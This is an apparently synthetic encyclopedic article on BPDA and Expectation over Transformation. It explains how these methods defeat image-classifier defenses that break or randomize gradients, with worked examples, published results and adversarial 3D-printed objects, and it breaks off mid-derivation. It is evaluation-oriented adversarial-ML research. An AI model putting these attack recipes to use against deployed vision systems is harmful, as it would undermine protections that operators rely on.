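# Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and Expectation over Transformation: attacking defenses that break or randomize gradients

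## Gradient attacks and defenses that hide the gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and Expectation over Transformation (EOT) are techniques for attacking image classifiers, the programs that assign a label such as "panda" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker with access to a classifier can use calculus to find the tiny change to each pixel that would most disrupt its prediction. Many defenses interfere with that calculation by first passing the picture through a step that has no useful derivative or that changes randomly between runs. BPDA replaces the missing derivative with that of a similar, smoother function, and EOT averages the derivative over many random runs. Anish Athalye and three co-authors published EOT in 2017. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA and used both techniques to attack a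 group of defenses from newly accepted papers, most of which failed.

### Classifiers, losses and the chain rule

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. The input is a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32-by-32 color picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 3,072 of these numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each a fairly simple function with adjustable constants called weights, and outputs a probability for every possible label. The label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

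A loss function measures how bad that answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is near zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which gives the direction of those changes.

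Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, applied layer by layer. If a network computes f(g(x)), the derivative of the result with respect to x is f′(g(x)) · g′(x), the sensitivity of the later step times the sensitivity of the earlier one. For layers with many inputs and outputs, the factors are matrices, but they multiply in the same way. The computer runs the network forward, stores the value at each layer, and works back from the loss to the input, multiplying in one factor per layer, so one bad factor can spoil the whole product. An attacker uses the same procedure but holds the weights fixed and computes the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

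### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labels a photograph a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a change too faint to see.

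Their explanation for why such small changes suffice is mostly addition. Suppose some unit in a network takes a weighted sum of all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, that every weight has size 0.1, and that the attacker may move each number by at most 0.031. If every number moves in the direction that its own weight favors, the sum shifts by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.031, or about 9.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by less than 0.2. The attacker therefore needs to know the right sign for each pixel, and the gradient supplies it. In the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L once and moves every pixel value by the full allowance:

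x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The allowance ε is the perturbation budget, and it has meaning only with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can be the same size as a small change to many. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8/256, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels that a digital image normally stores. Real attackers rarely work under limits like these. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

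An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, which is harder. Athalye and his co-authors used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because many of its classes are closely related and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. Defenses are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This is only an upper estimate, since a better attack can lower it.

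One step is crude. The standard stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point in the box of images that lie within ε of it.
2. Run the classifier forward, compute the loss for the correct label, and backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
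4. Pull any value that has left the box, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps start again from another random point.

The update is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss at the current point x_t. A targeted attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images to test how much the starting point matters. They found many distinct peaks in the loss, nearly all of about the same height, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. However, the networks in that experiment had usable gradients, so the results don't support the conjecture for defenses that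 break the gradient.

### How a gradient disappears

Suppose a defense g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the classifier f. Both 0.42 and 0.43 become 0.4. Because the output of g doesn't change when the input changes slightly, g′ is zero, and so is the product f′(g(x)) · g′(x). PGD therefore computes a gradient of zero and stays where it started. Yet the attacker's budget of 0.031 is enough to raise 0.42 to 0.451, which rounds to 0.5. The value that reaches the classifier then changes by 0.1, about three times the budget. A nearby image may therefore still fool the classifier, even though the gradient at the starting image is zero.

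With a wrong derivative, PGD keeps stepping in a direction that does not raise the loss. When the derivative is random, its signs flip between runs and one step may undo the last. The sign function makes this worse because it discards magnitude, so even a derivative of one billionth that is purely rounding error produces a full step.

The general name for this effect is gradient masking. Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors used the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for techniques that leave a model without useful gradients. To get around it, they trained a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and used them against the target. Defensive distillation, a well-regarded defense at the time, resisted the one-step attack when they computed it directly on the defended model, but not when they computed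 it on the substitute.

Training can also cause masking in a network with no unusual components. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an ImageNet classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples. The network had in effect learned to weaken the one-step attack. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient did not point in a useful direction for the attack.

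Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how a defense is built, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. Rounding is the most obvious cause, but numerical instability can also cause them, even in an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class models, trained on voting datasets, whose confidence often reached exactly 1 and 0 in floating-point arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the true one, so it is zero when the model is right with a confidence of exactly 1. A modified loss function overcame the problem.

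Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in a transformation of its input. A gradient computed from one random draw applies only to that draw, and the next draw will give a different gradient.

Some defenses run a neural network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. Backpropagation through that network multiplies many factors together, so the gradient can vanish or explode. A hundred factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of two to about 10³⁰, neither of which is useful to an optimizer.

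BPDA is mainly used against shattered gradients and EOT against stochastic ones. For vanishing and exploding gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed reparameterization, which searches over a different set of variables so that the long computation drops out of the derivative. Some gradient masking falls outside these three kinds. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened targets instead of fully certain ones, can mask gradients without shattering, randomizing or shrinking them.

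### Warning signs

If a defender runs PGD and finds high robust accuracy, either the model is robust or the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a broken attack. Each is a comparison that should have a particular result if the attack is working. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense, but knows only the distribution of the random values that the defense will draw at test time. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model.

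- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. Many small steps allow the attacker to correct course, so a worse result suggests that the search is stuck at a poor local optimum.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and more.
- Attacks with no budget limit fall short of 100% success. Without a limit the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid gray, as Carlini and colleagues observe, and nobody can classify that better than by guessing.
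- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random noise is a very inefficient way to look for them, and a working gradient should win easily.
- A larger budget does not bring more success. The larger box contains the smaller one, along with every adversarial example in it.

The black-box comparison has the best record of detecting real cases. Tramèr and his co-authors found that a one-step attack computed on the defended network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack transferred from a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Papernot's group found a wider gap on a model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.15. When changes of up to 0.4 were allowed, the direct attack succeeded 43% of the time and an attack computed on a substitute model succeeded 71% of the time. Researchers still rely on this test. *Fluently Lying* (2026) calls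 stronger results from black-box attacks than from white-box ones the primary signature of obfuscated gradients, and *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this pattern for a defense based on image compression, which withstood attacks using gradients computed through the defense but failed against black-box attacks.

However, Carlini and colleagues note that the gradient-free attacks of 2019 did badly against randomized models, so these comparisons could miss gradient masking in a randomized defense. They describe their whole checklist, which includes the comparisons, as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

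A symptom can also come from an ordinary flaw in the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) points out that many attack programs return the last image on their path even when an earlier one had already fooled the model. Others stop before they converge. A warning sign therefore shows that the attack is underperforming but doesn't identify the cause. Passing the tests is even weaker evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks on a new defense improve with more iterations and larger budgets. This rules out some familiar failures, but an attack can improve steadily and still be far from the best one available.

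### Adaptive attacks and the ICLR 2018 defenses

The weakest attacker a defender can choose to test against does not know that the defense exists and attacks the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner used this "zero-knowledge" attacker in 2017 solely to show that some defenses failed even against it. They later regretted not stating this purpose explicitly, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the attacker as a threat in its own right.

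An adaptive attacker studies how a finished defense works and designs an attack for it. The reason to assume such an attacker comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A defense may still rely on secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract, such as encryption keys or fresh random draws from a known distribution. The attacker must stay within the perturbation budget that the defense claims to withstand, but Athalye and colleagues reject any rule that limits the attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

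They applied this standard to papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They selected the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, including a detection method whose creators had not meant it as a defense. They left out two defenses with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model stated in its paper.

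Robust accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six fully broken defenses and to 5% and 9% for the other two. These figures are for each defense alone, without the adversarial training that some of the papers added. The partially broken defense kept 55%. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. One had a robust accuracy of 47% at a budget of 0.031 and the other 15% at 0.015, and the attackers could not push either below its originally claimed accuracy.

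## Thermometer encoding: replacing the gradient of a quantized input

Thermometer encoding, one of the four defenses whose accuracy fell to 0%, quantizes a picture before the classifier receives it, meaning that it replaces each number with one of a few allowed levels. This leaves PGD with a gradient of zero, as rounding did above. BPDA avoids the problem by keeping the quantizer as it is and changing only the backward calculation.

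### The straight-through estimator

People who train neural networks ran into this problem before attackers did. If a neuron outputs only 0 or 1, its derivative is zero, so backpropagation cannot adjust the weights that come before it. In 2013, Bengio, Léonard and Courville described a remedy called the straight-through estimator. The forward pass computes the 0-or-1 output, and the backward pass treats the neuron as if it had left its input unchanged.

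Athalye and colleagues applied the same trick to defenses. Many defenses consist of a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, and the output of g has to look much like its input, because otherwise the classifier would stop recognizing ordinary pictures. So g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x itself has a derivative of 1, and the attacker uses that 1 in place of g′(x). The chain-rule product f′(g(x)) · g′(x) becomes

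∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the defense on the current image, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the resulting image, and applies that gradient to the current image. For a whole image, the derivative of g is a matrix, which the attacker replaces with the identity matrix. This assumes that each output pixel depends only on the matching input pixel and changes by the same amount.

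That assumption is slightly wrong at every step. The attack still works because it takes many steps, and the errors largely average out.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image has one pixel, and a defense rounds its value to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The pixel starts at 0.40, which rounds to u = 0.50. The attacker wants to raise the loss u². The derivative of u² with respect to u is 2u, which is 1.0 here, but the derivative of the rounding is 0, so the true gradient is 0 and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

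With the identity as the surrogate, the gradient is 2u · 1 = 1.0. Its sign is positive, so the attacker adds 0.05 and repeats.

| Step | Pixel x | Rounded value u | Loss u² | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
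| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 | 1.5 |

The boundary between 0.50 and 0.75 lies at 0.625, and the fifth step crosses it. The loss does not change during the first four steps, so a search that kept only steps that raised the loss would have stopped immediately.

BPDA can only find adversarial examples that exist within the budget. With a budget of 0.20, the projection would hold the pixel at 0.60 and the attack would fail, because no value between 0.20 and 0.60 rounds to anything above 0.50.

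The approximation could go wrong because the attacker in this example uses the slope of the loss at 0.50 to predict what will happen at 0.75. The prediction is right for u², but if the loss rose just above 0.50 and then fell before 0.75, the same five steps would leave the attacker worse off.

### The general method

The identity is only one possible surrogate. A non-differentiable step may sit in the middle of a network, or its output may have a different shape from its input. For these cases the attacker looks for any differentiable function s that behaves roughly like the troublesome step q. If a stands for the layers before q and f for the layers after it, the true gradient and the BPDA gradient are

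true: f′(q(a(x))) · q′(a(x)) · a′(x)

BPDA: f′(q(a(x))) · s′(a(x)) · a′(x)

Only the middle factor differs. The algorithm is:

1. Run the complete defended classifier on the current image, with the real q in place, and store the value at every layer.
2. Compute the loss and backpropagate as usual to the output of q.
3. Multiply by the derivative of the surrogate s, evaluated at the value that entered q.
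4. Backpropagate through the remaining layers to the pixels.
5. Take a PGD step with this gradient, project the result back into the budget, and return to step 1.
6. Count the attack as a success only if the real defended classifier gives a wrong label.

BPDA therefore only supplies the gradient for an attack such as PGD. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks using BPDA often need more iterations than attacks with correct gradients. They also note that BPDA can help against a network that is already differentiable, if the surrogate's gradient is more useful than the real one.

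Software libraries soon implemented the method. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a PyTorch toolbox with a component named BPDAWrapper. Given a defense and a substitute function, it returns a module that computes the defense on the forward pass and differentiates the substitute on the backward pass. Using the identity as the substitute takes one line: `BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)`. A user can also supply the backward calculation directly. The wrapper makes the programming trivial, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the substitute.

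### Why the real defense stays in the forward pass

Replacing q with s only on the backward pass works better than replacing it everywhere and attacking the resulting smooth network. Athalye and colleagues tried using a smooth replacement on both passes and found it many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The same approach was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model before classification.

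The one-pixel defense shows how this can fail. Suppose the classifier makes mistakes only on values between 0.55 and 0.62. An attacker who replaces the rounding with the identity in both passes soon reaches 0.60 and finds that the smooth network misclassifies it. The real defense rounds 0.60 to 0.50, which the classifier gets right. The classifier never receives a value between 0.50 and 0.75, so the error the attacker found cannot occur in the deployed system. With the real rounding in the forward pass, the attacker would have measured the loss at 0.50 and kept searching.

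The forward pass also determines where the attacker evaluates the later layers' derivatives. A deep network can have quite different gradients at two nearby points, so the attacker needs the gradient at the point the classifier receives.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to break networks' nearly linear response to their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that this response lets thousands of tiny changes add up.

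With l levels, the encoding turns a pixel value x into l bits. The k-th bit is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. A brighter pixel has a longer run of ones, like the column in a thermometer.

Ordinary gradient descent does not work on these codes, so Buckman and his co-authors designed an attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over the discrete codes. They used it to test the defense and to generate examples for adversarial training.

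The identity cannot serve as a surrogate here, because one number goes in and ten come out. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each bit:

s(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66, the ten ramps are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding these values up gives the correct thermometer code, 1111110000. Their paper states that rounding down (the "floor") recovers the code, but that gives ten zeros. This error does not affect the method as they describe it, because BPDA uses the real encoding on the forward pass and takes only the derivative from the ramps.

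That derivative is 1 for each ramp that has started to rise and 0 for the others. At 0.66, the BPDA gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the loss derivatives for the first six bits. The seventh bit contributes nothing, although a brighter pixel would switch it on next. The ramps also match the code's values poorly, since the sixth ramp is at 0.06 where the code has a 1. A network that has only received zeros and ones would probably behave oddly if given such fractions, which may be why replacing both passes worked so badly.

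On CIFAR-10, a thermometer-encoded network had a robust accuracy of 50% against LS-PGA with a budget of 0.031. Even with this crude surrogate, BPDA lowered the accuracy to 1% with a budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031. The encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network.

Adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA had raised the claimed accuracy under attack to 80%. Athalye and his co-authors reproduced the 80% against LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without any encoding. They explain that the network was trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to withstand a strong one. The original evaluation contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

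### Pixel discretization

Thermometer encoding changes both the format and the precision of the input. Pixel discretization only replaces each pixel value with the nearest of k allowed values. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether choosing those values carefully could make the defense work against BPDA.

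Their surrogate is a weighted average of the allowed values c₁ to cₖ, in which nearer values count for more:

s(x) = Σ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

A larger α concentrates the weight on the nearest value, and in the limit the formula becomes the real discretization. A smaller α makes the function smoother and its gradient easier to use. They ran 100 attack steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 40 on CIFAR-10. These are the results for evenly spaced levels and ordinary classifiers that nobody had retrained for the defense:

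| Dataset and budget | Levels | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 (no defense) | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 (no defense) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |

The MNIST result is surprising because the attack was designed for defenses like this one, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Much of the robustness is real, because most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white. A budget of 0.3 can't push a pixel from 0.05 across the boundary between the two levels at 0.5. Only the gray pixels at the edges of a stroke are close enough to cross. Chen and colleagues also developed a certificate for individual images, a calculation that guarantees the correct label against every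 possible attack within the budget.

Photographs do not have this structure because their colors spread over the whole range. With many levels, a boundary is always close by, and with few levels the classifier can no longer recognize the picture. Chen and colleagues tried to find better levels in the data. One algorithm picks the most common pixel color, deletes every color within a set distance of it, and repeats. With 300 such colors on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 7.6%, close to the 4.2% measured without the defense.

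They also proved that if pixels form well-separated clusters, the chosen levels lie within a distance ν of the cluster centers, and the classifier alone withstands changes of size ν, then the quantizer and classifier together withstand changes of up to 5ν. CIFAR-10's pixels do not form such clusters.

Retraining the classifier on discretized pictures helped more. With eight discretization levels, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.3% without an attack and 28.1% under attack. That is a larger gain than the paper's negative conclusion suggests, but the attack budget was only two brightness levels, and 40 steps is few for an attack with approximate gradients. For an adversarially trained classifier and an attack budget of eight brightness levels, discretization changed accuracy little, from 45.5% without it to 47.2% at best.

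### Networks with binary weights and activations

Engineers also quantize the network itself, storing its weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers (activations), at low precision to save memory and time. The extreme case is a binarized network, in which every weight is −1 or +1.

Quantized networks can look robust by accident. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255. A full-precision ResNet-18 fell to 0% accuracy, while one with binary weights kept 27%. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78%, and still kept 59% after 20 random restarts. More iterations didn't help, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision network worked better than those made by attacking the target directly, which are two of the usual warning signs.

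The networks with binary activations were trained with the straight-through estimator, so backpropagation already had a surrogate for the hard steps. The failure came from another factor in the chain rule, the gradient of the loss, which vanishes when the network is too confident, as it did for the voting classifiers above. A classifier uses softmax to turn its final scores into probabilities. If a two-class network gives scores of 40 and 0, the probability of the first class differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it rounds to 1 in a computer's usual number formats. The gradient then vanishes, and no surrogate for an earlier step can recover it.

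Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the scores by a positive constant β before softmax. With β = 0.1, the scores become 4 and 0, the probability becomes 0.982, and the gradient no longer vanishes. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the prediction. But β also multiplies the sensitivity of the scores to the pixels, so the gradient would vanish again at β = 0. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore propose two rules for choosing β. One sets β from the average sensitivity of the scores and limits it so that the correct class's probability stays at least 0.01 below 1. The other picks the β that makes the gradient respond most strongly to small changes in the image.

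With either rule, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% on all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights. The VGG-16 that had kept 78% fell to 0.02% or less. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so rescaling alone could not have helped, and the attack must have improved because of entries that had been exactly zero. A different loss function, designed to avoid the same saturation, also brought the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0%.

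So a suitable surrogate is necessary for these networks but not sufficient, and an attacker has to check the other factors as well.

### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

In a spiking neural network, each neuron adds up its input over several time steps in a running total called the membrane potential. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron emits a 1, called a spike, and resets; otherwise it emits a 0. Researchers study these networks mainly because they can use very little energy. Every neuron applies a hard threshold at every time step, so the network contains thousands of shattered gradients in sequence.

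Spiking networks are usually trained with a backward surrogate, a smooth bump centered on the threshold. The exact shape of the bump matters little for training but a great deal for attacks. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) kept the forward pass unchanged and compared seven surrogates in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the attack success rate for five of them at a budget of 0.031.

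| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, trained directly | CIFAR-10, converted from an ordinary network | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained (HIRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 37.9% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 80.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 26.2% |

An evaluator who tested the directly trained network with the fast sigmoid alone would have concluded that it withstood 83% of attacks, when the true figure is at most 5%. The ranking of the functions also changes from network to network. The fast sigmoid was nearly useless on one network and fairly good on the next, and the piecewise exponential, the worst in two of these columns, did best on a spiking network for ImageNet.

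At a distance d from the threshold, the arctangent surrogate is 1/(1 + π²d²) and the fast sigmoid is 1/(1 + (1 + d)²). Between d = 0 and d = 2, the first falls by a factor of about 40 and the second by a factor of 5. The fast sigmoid therefore gives considerable weight to neurons that are too far from the threshold for a small change to the image to flip them. This may be why it gave the attack misleading gradients on the directly trained network, but it doesn't explain the 83.5% on the converted one.

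Evaluators often attack with the surrogate from training, since the code already contains it, but according to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), this can produce ineffective attacks and a false impression of security. The results for HIRE, an adversarial training method for spiking networks, only partly support this. Xu and colleagues found that the surrogate from HIRE's own training was the best on CIFAR-10, at 98.5%, but reached only 68.0% on CIFAR-100, where the piecewise linear function reached 95.9%. A simple precaution, used in the sparse-connectivity paper, is to try several surrogates on each image and count the image as broken if any of them succeeds.

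The same doubt applies to explanations of why spiking networks seem robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNet spiking networks resist attacks about as well as some leading defenses, and links this to input gradients with few nonzero entries. But sparse gradients are also a sign of gradient masking, and Xu and colleagues had already broken an undefended SEW-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a 92.3% success rate.

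*MPD-SGR* (2025) proposes a defense that moves membrane potentials out of the region where the surrogate has a nonzero gradient. Some of the benefit could be real, because a neuron far from its threshold is harder to flip. But the defense also weakens the gradient for an attacker who reuses that surrogate, so a convincing test would need to include attacks with wider surrogates.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, put the underlying trade-off into a formula. Let g be the surrogate bump, scaled so that the area under it is 1, and let u be a neuron's distance from its threshold. They define

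G(u) = the area under g between −|u| and |u|

When G is near 1, almost all of the bump lies closer to the threshold than this neuron does, so almost no gradient gets through. A tall, narrow bump is closer to the real step function, but it pushes G toward 1 for most neurons. A low, wide bump lets the gradient through but makes it less accurate.

The solution gives each neuron its own bump width at every time step and for every image. The attack keeps a running average of |u| and sets the sharpness of the bump to a constant divided by that average. Neurons that stay near the threshold get a narrow bump, and neurons that stay far away get a wide one. Because G is concave, this rule keeps the average of G below a limit that the attacker chooses.

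They tested the method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a modified PGD with momentum and adaptive steps. Attacks using the surrogate from training succeeded 75.1% of the time. Tuning the surrogate's sharpness to the best single value raised this to 84.0%, and the adaptive version reached 88.4%. Most of the gain came from tuning the sharpness, which earlier evaluators had left at its training value. On a network built from parallel spiking neurons, a newer design without the usual reset, success rose from 78.6% to 98.6%, so nearly all of its apparent robustness was an artifact of the surrogate.

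Even these figures may overstate the networks' robustness, since the attack's success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations. Short tests can also rank the surrogates wrongly. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a surrogate that adapts to the membrane potentials, but Wang and colleagues found it weaker than the plain training surrogate after 100 iterations. They suggest that it looked better in earlier comparisons because those stopped after 10 iterations. Adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses 5 to 10 steps with the training surrogate, which repeats the mistake of training thermometer-encoded networks against LS-PGA.

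The adaptive surrogate fell slightly behind an older method in one setting, spiking networks with a Poisson encoder. This encoder turns each pixel into random spikes, with more spikes for brighter pixels. Wang and colleagues had to average the gradient over repeated random encodings with EOT, and they kept the surrogate's sharpness fixed while doing so to limit the bias in the average. Their attack succeeded 62.8% of the time, against 63.6% for the older method, which is based on firing rates and spike timing.

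## Random resizing: averaging the gradient over a defense's randomness

A defense that transforms the image at random often has a usable derivative, but the derivative changes on every run. EOT averages the gradient over those runs. It was first used to fool classifiers that received their images from a camera.

### Adversarial objects

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2017) showed that adversarial attacks can work on systems that view the world through a camera. These systems had seemed fairly safe because, by 2017, several research groups had found that adversarial images often stopped working after a small change in angle or distance. An ordinary attack fits the perturbation to one exact array of pixels, and a camera never records the same array twice. The new attack accounted for this variation while searching for the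 perturbation.

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ close to the original x that maximizes log P(y | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y. In EOT, the attacker also chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes in brightness and camera noise. The classifier receives t(x′), where t is a random draw from T, and the attacker solves

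maximize E_{t∼T}[log P(y | t(x′))]

subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

Here E_{t∼T} is the average over draws of t, and d measures distance. The constraint compares the two inputs after the transformation because x need not be a picture. For a 3D object, x is the texture, a flat sheet of color wrapped around the shape, and t(x) is a rendering of the object from some angle. The constraint therefore limits how different the renderings look rather than how different the textures are.

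In practice, the researchers replaced the hard limit with a penalty and maximized

E_{t∼T}[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

LAB is a color space in which straight-line distance roughly matches the difference people see. A larger λ penalizes visible changes more heavily.

This search needs the derivative of a rendering with respect to the texture. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering of a texture x is Mx + b for some matrix M and background b. Athalye and his co-authors modified a renderer to output the information that determines M and b, then differentiated Mx + b. New poses are slow to compute, so each step averaged over 40 poses, only 8 of them new.

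For objects they intended to print, they widened the distribution to include camera noise and lighting between half and double strength. They also included errors of up to 30% in each color channel because their 3D printer reproduced colors poorly. They then photographed a printed turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a printed baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, with both labels picked at random.

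| Test | Views of each item | Attacker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints every time. When it did not call the altered turtle a rifle, it often chose something similar, such as a revolver or a holster. Results for the rendered objects varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so some of them worked much less reliably than the turtle. The photographs are only an informal sample, since the photographers walked around each object taking pictures.

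Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their perturbations were plainly visible. They also describe a distribution that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would destroy any adversarial perturbation but also any ordinary picture. A defender who randomizes the input therefore has reason to keep the randomness mild, so that the classifier can still recognize the picture.

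### The gradient of an average

If one perturbation works from thousands of camera angles, it may also work through the random transformations inside a defense. Athalye and his co-authors concluded that such defenses are not secure. The turtle alone doesn't establish that, because a defense claims only to withstand changes within a stated budget, and the turtle had no such limit. But the same mathematics applies, and the attacker's task is easier because a white-box attacker can copy the exact distribution of transformations from the defense's code, while someone printing a turtle has to guess how cameras and lamps will behave. The budget applies to the image the attacker submits, so the usual limit on x′ − x replaces the average distance.

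The attacker wants to raise the average loss

F(x) = E_{t∼T}[L(f(t(x)))]

Suppose the defense has n possible transformations t₁ to tₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then F is an ordinary weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

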